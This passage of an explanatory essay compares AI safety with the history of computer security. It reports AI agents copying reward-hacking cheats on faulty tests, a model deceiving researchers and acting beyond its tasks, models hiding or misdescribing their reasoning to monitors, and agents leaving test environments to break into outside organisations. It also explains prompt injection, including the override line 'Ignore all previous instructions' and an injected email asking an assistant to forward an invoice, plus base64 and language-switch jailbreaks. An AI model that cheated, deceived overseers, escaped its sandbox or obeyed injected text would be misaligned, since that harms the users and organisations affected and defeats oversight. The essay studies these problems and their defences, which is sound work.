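Vaid considers two explanations for why the cheats spread. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, since the same cheat spread much more when it was labeled accepted in the record. Agents working alone also cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading only the sentence about what counts as accepted. Or agents may learn how to cheat from the record, which contains working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation. Both could be true.

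Cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, against 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent, so most of the effect stayed within one conversation. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds after Vaid planted a single cheater. When honest agents posted warnings, it was held to 12 per cent. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task contained a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

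Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that a developer can train a model not to cheat, at least on this kind of problem. The result is weaker evidence about Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

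In autumn 2026 related behaviour disrupted a product launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), OpenAI called the change a delay and said it had to balance the model's progress in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Although o3 had gone on sale in 2025 despite its cheating, misbehaviour in testing was now, ten years after the 2016 paper, a reason to hold back a product.

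### Why prompt injection has no simple repair

In a *prompt injection*, a model obeys text in the material it is processing as if it were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, after others had shown that a line telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions often worked. The security firm Preamble later said it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. Willison's warning came from outside the AI companies, but it was public more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

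Willison took the name "prompt injection" from *SQL injection*, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers know how to prevent this by sending the database the command first and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command.

A language model receives instructions and data in the same input. The software around it joins the company's rules, the user's request and any document the user mentions into one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates the probability of every possible next token from the whole sequence so far. Companies put special markers around the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. Nothing outside this calculation stops a sentence in the document from influencing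 the output as strongly as the user's request does. Developers cannot make the model ignore the document entirely, because then it could not summarise it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the morning's email and list the day's tasks, and one message, from a stranger, asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. An assistant that can only write text might produce a strange list, but one that can also send email might send the invoice. The flaw in both cases is that the assistant may follow instructions in the text it reads. That flaw had not changed, but it became more dangerous as companies gave models more tools.

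### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's main response was to train models to rank their instructions. In 2024 its researchers described an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the company's rules outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text from websites or other tools comes last. They trained a model on many examples of conflicting instructions to ignore the lower-ranked one. Its resistance to attacks improved by 63 per cent on one test, and it also resisted some attacks not included in its training.

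Other companies use similar training, usually with filters that look for suspicious text. The training barely inconveniences customers and makes attacks harder. But the model only learns a tendency to follow the ranking, so an attacker just has to find wording for which that tendency is weak. Williams-King and colleagues, who compare AI safety with computer security, regard this kind of training as another round of patching.

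In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, including trained models and filters. The inventors of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The inventors had repeated the error Anderson warned about in 1972, when he wrote that a failed attack leaves the security of a system unknown.

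### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and limit the harm this can cause. In March 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that does this. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the budget. His address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address, find the budget, send it.
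2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels against a written policy. If the policy forbids sending the budget to an address taken from an untrusted file, the software stops or asks the user.

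Hiding the sentence "delete all files" in the notes has no effect, because the model that reads the notes cannot change the program. An attacker can still fool the second model by replacing Bob's address with his own, but the false address carries the label of the file it came from, so the check in the last step can catch it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper on using the design in companies, explains how CaMeL differs from a sandbox like those around phone apps. A sandbox that permits email also lets an injected instruction send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where the data in each action came from, and it treats the model as a black box, so its protection does not depend on what the model has learned. The paper also finds that CaMeL's programs, which use a restricted form of Python, are still flexible enough to make it hard to prove in advance where information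 can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops of limited length.

On a standard set of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its guarantees in force, against 84 per cent for an undefended system, and it used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if they are strict, the software asks for approval so often that users may agree without reading. CaMeL cannot help when hostile text makes a summary false. The design is also awkward for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the program is written before anybody opens the documents, while the next step depends on what the email says.

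Parts of the idea have reached ordinary products. In December 2025 Google described protections for AI agents in its Chrome browser. A separate model compares each action an agent proposes with the user's goal, and the browser limits which sites the agent may read from or write to. These protections are looser than CaMeL because they still rely on a model's judgement, but that model does not see the content of web pages, so text on a page cannot influence it directly.

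### How often the attacks still work

In November 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 4.5, from tests with attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had collected. A single attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If every attempt were an independent draw with that chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Success measured |
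|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured figures are lower because in some situations every attack fails, even after repeated attempts. Still, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded in most situations. Competing models did worse in the same test.

How often attacks succeed depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had failed in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 79 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent with the company's extra safeguards switched on. These tests used determined attackers and do not measure how many customers suffer an attack.

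Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be "fully solved". A month earlier, Anthropic had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1 per cent and said that this was still a meaningful risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, still has a separate section on prompt injection. Both companies nevertheless sell agents that read email and browse the web. The agents ask users to confirm sensitive actions, and the companies accept the remaining risk because an agent that could not read strangers' text would have few uses.

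### What safety frameworks promise

Some of the companies also worried early about misuse of their models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. In 2023 the leading developers began to publish *safety frameworks*, policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December.

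The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards. Management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

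Each company sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the terms. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training if it could not be sure in advance that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Such a framework depends on the company's willingness to keep following it, and on public embarrassment if it does not.

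### The biological safeguards of 2025

Safety frameworks did change products in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection than any of its earlier models. Tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic could not rule it out, and its policy required the stricter protection in that case. The company added separate models, called *classifiers*, that monitor questions and answers in real time and block material that would help make such weapons. It also added more than 100 measures against theft of the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

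OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. One program picked out conversations about biology, and a second model decided whether an answer was dangerous.

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers with 10,000 artificial attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing needed by about 24 per cent. By January 2026 Anthropic had a version that needed about 1 per cent more computing. Attackers can still get past such classifiers, as a few people did in a public contest.

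AI companies paid for safeguards against helping with dangerous pathogens even though no customers had demanded them, which is a better result than the Orange Book achieved at its higher levels. The circumstances were favourable, because very few customers need such help and blocking the subject left the product almost unchanged for everyone else. Reward hacking and prompt injection can't be blocked as easily, because customers are paying for models that find clever solutions and act on documents.

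### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers protect a model only while the company controls the weights. If somebody steals the weights, or the company publishes them, anyone who has them can run the model without the classifiers. Ordinary safety training also gives little protection then, because anyone with the weights can train it away.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by removing dangerous material from a model's training text. In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch, with and without documents about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the dangerous subjects and about as well on others. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models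 on about 300 million tokens of biological text. This worked far less well on the filtered models than on models that had learned the material and then received safety training.

The experiment used small models. Filtering also fails if a user can supply the missing documents or the model can search for them. Anthropic reported a milder result the same month. Its filter cut the margin by which a model beat random guessing on questions about weapons by a third, and left other abilities intact. OpenAI used filtering for the model weights it published that August.

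Filtering training data suits subjects that relatively few documents cover. It is less suited to cyberattacks, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, and it does not prevent reward hacking, which a model can discover by itself during training.

### The first model at the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks in Astra, a model it was still developing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed the work, as its framework required. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests of the safeguards.

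Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework itself, and that new monitoring of the model added about 20 per cent to its computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The model went on sale that month, and its safety report is dated 3 September.

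The release came less than four weeks after the first public notice. The framework made OpenAI spend money and computing power on safeguards that it might otherwise have postponed. It did not show that those safeguards were enough, because OpenAI made that judgement itself, under rules it was rewriting at the time.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Hugging Face breach had exposed a gap in these policies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. A few weeks later, Anthropic said that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

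The companies and outside researchers then reported smaller incidents, some of which had happened before July. ABC News listed several in October. On 18 July an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked it as spam, and no officer received it. OpenAI found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but saw no sign of a break-in. The research group Transluce reported failed attempts on a Canadian government site, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

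These events happened while companies were training or testing models. Much of what a framework requires applies before a release, and for most capabilities OpenAI required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The companies were also slow to notice what was happening. Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May.

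Critics of the industry attribute many of the incidents to lapses in ordinary security. They have a good case, because computer security has studied how to keep a program inside a test environment since the 1960s, and monitoring logs is part of that work. Researchers interviewed for *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) replied that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, and Sabin concluded that the companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Stronger controls would have stopped some of these agents, but a company that relies on them alone has to get them right every time, against models that it is training to be better at finding flaws.

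OpenAI found the visits to government sites while reviewing its models' unexpected behaviour. It disclosed the visits and announced a pause in training the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

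On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who helped train Anthropic's models, resigned and left the industry. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because it had a reputation for caring more about safety, according to Philbrick (2026) in *Slate*'s newsletter. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's view that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the commercial pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

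Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate of the risk is a personal one that cannot be checked against past cases. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, since he runs the work and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

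A month later, David Robinson criticized how OpenAI worked. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its products, and resigned after three and a half years. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

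OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures address Robinson's examples better than his main objection, because each one improves the company's response to failures that have already happened. OpenAI's decision days earlier to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence in its favor.

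In November the dispute spread to models that nobody outside the companies had seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's researchers had produced a similar effect in their March 2025 experiment.

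Mills's sources were anonymous, and some feared that their executives would put profit first, so they may not represent the staff as a whole. But the companies' replies did not contradict the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. Its one example was a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to allow for more security. Neither company published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether the unreleased models were under control.

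## How far the comparison between computer security and AI holds

Several researchers have argued that AI developers are repeating the computer industry's mistakes. One of the most detailed arguments came in January 2025 from Williams-King and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's language models possible.

### Safety added after training

Williams-King and colleagues base their central argument on the order in which developers train a model. A developer first trains the model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called *pre-training*, and only afterward trains it on a much smaller set of examples showing which requests to refuse. They compare adding this refusal training with adding security to a finished computer system. People can send a model far more kinds of input than the examples cover, so the model still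 answers some requests it should refuse. A prompt that causes this is called a *jailbreak*.

The researchers give two examples from 2024 models. ChatGPT refused to say which tools somebody needs to cut down a stop sign, but it accepted the same question in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Its answer began with "definitely", but the rest decoded to near nonsense, so the user learned nothing even though the training had not stopped the model from accepting the request. A model also refused a question in Japanese about breaking a car, then answered it when the user asked for the reply in English. The researchers suspect that the training contained examples in each language but none that mixed them.

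The history of computer security gives mixed support to the argument for starting early. Security was one of the main goals of Multics from the start, and two officers still broke into it. Microsoft's late additions to Windows stopped the Blaster worm from taking over one version, but memory errors remained the main kind of flaw. In AI, the best evidence for starting early is the experiment with filtered training texts, because the effect of filtering was much harder to undo than that of safety training.

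### Which analogies are exact

Williams-King and colleagues draw six analogies. The closest is between prompt injection and memory corruption, such as a buffer overflow. In both, the system keeps instructions and data together, and an attacker gets it to treat data as an instruction. The sentence "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

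The repairs are less alike, because a programming language has exact rules about what counts as data, which a compiler can enforce, and ordinary language has none. CaMeL therefore enforces the separation outside the model. A similar problem on websites took the industry years to solve. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a specialist who had attacked and defended systems since 2000, describes sites that displayed visitors' input in a way that made the browser run it as a program. One client received the same finding every year, because its programmers blocked each attack he had reported instead of converting all input into plain text. He recalls that the industry needed a great many examples before it understood the right repair, and he doubts that AI researchers will get as many.

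Jailbreaks also closely resemble undiscovered software flaws, at least in the effort required of each side, since an attacker needs one opening while a defender has to find them all. Williams-King and colleagues cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences generally ineffective. They also point out that some 9,000 papers on tricking image-recognition programs produced no lasting defence. But correcting a software flaw removes it, whereas training against a jailbreak only makes it less likely to work. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can improve the defences for every customer at once, while PHP's developers had to wait for website owners to install their repair.

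AI models can also be compared to programs that behave well only while someone is watching. Analysts run suspicious software inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, and some malicious programs look for signs of one, such as an unusually small hard drive. Much Russian ransomware does nothing on a computer with a Cyrillic keyboard. A model might likewise detect that it has no internet connection and behave differently in the test. But somebody wrote the check into the malicious program, while a model would have to acquire it during training without anyone intending it. The model's check would be harder to find because it wouldn't appear in the source code.

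The analogy between reward hacking and internet routing is the loosest. The companies that run the internet's networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a dishonest one can announce a false route to divert other people's traffic. Engineers want to add cryptographic signatures to show who made each announcement. But a model that cheats on a faulty test is doing what its training rewarded, so the mistake is in the scoring, and a signature would not correct it. Routing is a better example of security added late, and the researchers use it for that too.

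Finally, Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods. They cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program and reduced its error rate to 0.01 per thousand lines. That is about four errors in the whole program, whereas the usual rate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines would produce 6,000 to 20,000. But NASA could write down what its program was supposed to do. They acknowledge that a useful proof about an AI system would have to cover matters such as human intentions, which are hard to express in mathematics.

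The prediction that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences has mostly held. Nine months later, researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested, and in 2026 attacks still often worked against agents that operate a computer through its screen.

### What standards and testing achieved

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, examined the same history for lessons about testing. He wrote that setting security standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing anyone has to an answer, but has been "at best a partial success".

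Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a summary of this and seven other case studies, includes Baker's point that early choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo. The Orange Book is a good example. Schaefer writes that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, and Windows NT later earned its C2 rating only with the network disconnected. The AI companies' safety frameworks may have the same weakness. In 2023 the companies worried mainly about what customers would do with a released model, but in 2026 models broke into other companies' systems during testing.

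Microsoft contrasts fields that test products strictly before sale, such as aviation and medicines, with fields such as cybersecurity, where tests mainly provide information about risk. Microsoft is not a neutral judge, because it sells AI products and would bear some of the cost of strict testing. The use of looser testing in cybersecurity also doesn't show that it works better, since governments adopted it after a stricter approach had failed to attract customers. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, are more hopeful and present cybersecurity as proof that rules can encourage innovation. Android's move to a memory-safe programming language shows that security can make programmers more productive, but no rule required that move.

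### Why insurers may not make AI safer

Some people hope that legal liability will do what voluntary standards did not. They expect that an AI company that has to pay for harm will buy insurance, and that the insurer will demand safer products, as fire insurers did. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, reply that the American government had the same hope for cyber insurance in 2012. It expected insurers to learn from their claims which protections worked and to offer discounts to customers who used them.

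Insurers could not tell which customers were secure, so most set prices by a company's revenue and line of business. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully report that it used two-factor authentication even if some old accounts did not have it. Past claims were a poor guide because many incidents went unreported and attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry.

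Insurance that costs the same whatever precautions a company takes can be worse than no insurance. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $50 million, and can halve that chance by spending $300,000 a year. The spending cuts its expected annual loss from $1 million to $500,000, so an uninsured company comes out $200,000 a year ahead on average. If an insurer covers the loss for a fixed $1 million a year, the company saves nothing by spending the $300,000.

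Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same in AI, because few incidents become public and experts disagree about how to make a model safe. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead all those customers to file insurance claims at once. Unlike computer break-ins, AI harms can be accidents, which insurers usually find easier to predict. But models change too quickly for past accidents to help much in predicting new ones outside narrow uses.

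Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making two-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required such measures, but say they struggled to check whether customers complied. Two-factor authentication was also a known remedy, whereas reward hacking has no equivalent that an insurer could require. An employee of an AI insurance start-up, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their customers from lawsuits, even though his firm would benefit if they spread good practice. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and strained five more.

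Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports and audits early. California passed its first law on reporting data breaches in 2002, and a federal law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure followed 20 years later. Reporting laws have come faster for AI. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at leading AI companies.

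### Where the two histories differ

Schell and the Anderson panel could only advise the companies that built computers. People who worry about AI often work for its developers, and their tests can delay a product, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But employees who become managers also take on the company's commercial problems. Lipner had worked on security kernels for years before he cancelled DEC's kernel for business reasons.

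Companies that warn about their own products may also try to shape the rules for them. Hashim (2026), who favours strict regulation, argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft law Anthropic had circulated to members of Congress was much weaker than a bill already before them. He also argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. No computer maker of the 1970s had comparable influence over what counted as a secure system.

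The 1972 panel specified a design, the reference monitor, that was hard to build, but engineers could check whether a system had one. AI researchers have proposed several designs but have not agreed on one. Williams-King and colleagues describe a design in which the AI must supply a proof that an action is harmless and a simple program checks the proof. In another, the AI stays uncertain about what people want, so it asks before doing anything risky. In a third, the AI estimates the probability of harm and refuses to act if that probability exceeds a limit. Without an agreed design, an evaluator has to rely on testing, and Anderson's objection to treating failed attacks as proof of security applies in full.

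Only a few companies build the leading AI models, so a small number of decisions could change the whole field, but this advantage is limited. IBM dominated the computer market of the 1970s and preferred speed to clearing old data, so most customers got systems that reflected that preference. An agreement signed only by American companies would also leave out Chinese developers.

AI companies replace their models within months, while Windows kept its early design for decades. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4. A company could in principle use a better method in its next model without breaking millions of old programs. But companies keep using the old methods in new models. The same sentence worked against several generations of OpenAI's models because all of them processed instructions and data together, and customers' products also depend on this arrangement.

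The largest difference is that an AI system can cause harm with no attacker involved. Designers of a security kernel treat users' programs as potentially hostile but trust the kernel itself, and the people who examine it expect it to do what its code says. A model may pursue something its developers did not intend, even when all the software around it is correct. Some familiar defences still help, because an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot break into another company, whatever its reasons. But failures too rare for an attacker to find easily can still happen often in normal use. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, an attacker might search for months without finding such a request, yet a service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

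### The state as buyer and as regulator

In the 1980s the American government tried to make computers more secure by rating them and buying the better ones, but too few other customers did the same. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to protect AI companies against theft and tampering, compared that approach with three others. They expected a scheme based on federal purchases to achieve medium security, since only companies that wanted government business would join and strict requirements might drive them away. Binding standards scored highest on security but imposed the greatest burden. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and seven older schemes, but SCOMP's sales support their doubts about relying on government customers.

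Most of the current proposals do not depend on buyers.

| Measure | Who examines the models | Consequences for the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Limits on sale, or fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | Enforceable since 2 August |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A blocked release, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for harm to others | Discussion draft |
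| MONITOR Act (US) | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Independent organisations | A blocked release, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None in law | Voluntary |

The European powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever its customers want. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cover the first case, which concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, and formal investigations could open that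 month.

The case has already produced a dispute over words. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and that some argue its research exemption covers models under test. The term "named objects" in the Orange Book caused a similar problem. A European court can settle the Act's meaning, but the companies will release more models in the meantime.

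All three American bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the civilian home that Walker had wanted for computer security in 1980. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest and its delay the biggest problem. The Act would let the government issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Multics took nearly three years to get its rating and lost its manufacturer's support within a year. An AI rule with an 18-month delay would first apply to models that nobody had seen when Congress wrote it.

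The current arrangements for testing AI repeat more of the old faults. The Brennan Center reports that a 2026 presidential order made the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly responsible for a classified process for testing AI models. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third. An analyst in AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI* asked why the NSA decides in secret which models qualify when the Commerce Department has its own AI centre. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the order has no criteria for choosing the scheme's "trusted partners". Classifying the tests may keep useful details from attackers, but it also stops companies from preparing for the criteria and outside researchers from correcting them.

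Export controls have returned too. In June 2026 the security specialist Alex Stamos argued against an American ban on exporting two Anthropic models. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he described a dispute over a standard nobody had defined.

Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, can settle what counts as safe software or safe AI. An Ohio law already gives businesses some legal protection if they adopt controls such as NIST's. If an AI law offered similar protection, it might cover a company whose procedures had little effect on its models, much as manufacturers once wrote design documents only for the evaluators. Lipner called the Orange Book a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to mandate better security.

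### Outside auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a White House agreement that included independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum standards for their technical controls are due a month later. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish.

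Each company will hire its own auditor. Under the Common Criteria, this arrangement led companies to look for the most lenient laboratory. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the Senate a letter asking it to make audits mandatory and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards (ARI 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a stricter system in January. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could see training records and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, which relies less on the company's own statements, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 4 would rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and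 4.

The levels measure only the strength of the evidence, so they avoid the Orange Book's mistake of tying assurance to a fixed list of functions. Brundage and colleagues also write that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. To stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is most lenient, they propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments had the power to withdraw accreditation under the European scheme of the 1990s but never used it.

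Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits. One is UL Solutions, which grew out of the laboratory that American fire insurers set up in 1894. These contributors have useful experience, but they also stand to gain from demand for audits.

An outside tester can miss the same problems as the company that hired it. PostQuantum reports that the three breaches by Anthropic's models happened during misconfigured test runs involving Irregular, an independent evaluation firm, and that neither organisation noticed. The site compares AI testing with security assessments for companies that handle payment cards, several of which suffered major breaches after passing.

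### Whether the warnings are about the right dangers

Even if all these similarities hold, today's warnings about AI may be a poor guide to which harms matter. The studies of the 1970s concentrated on foreign spies and classified files. Banks cared more about altered records, and the public later suffered from worms, fraud and ransomware. The government spent years promoting labels that few customers needed. If AI companies and their critics are equally wrong today, an early law could lock in the wrong priorities.

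OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over concerns that people could use it to generate misleading text. When it released the model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Machine-written text became a nuisance later, but with much better models. Safety frameworks have since concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, while much of the trouble in 2026 came from agents that exceeded their instructions during tests.

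The 1970s studies were largely right about how systems would fail but often wrong about who would suffer. Anderson wrote his warning about unchecked writes to memory for the Air Force, but it described the kind of error that later exposed millions of home computers to attack. Warnings about reward hacking and prompt injection also describe how systems fail, and tests have confirmed both. Predictions that AI will help terrorists make a pathogen, or will kill everyone within a decade, depend on many more assumptions about people and events.

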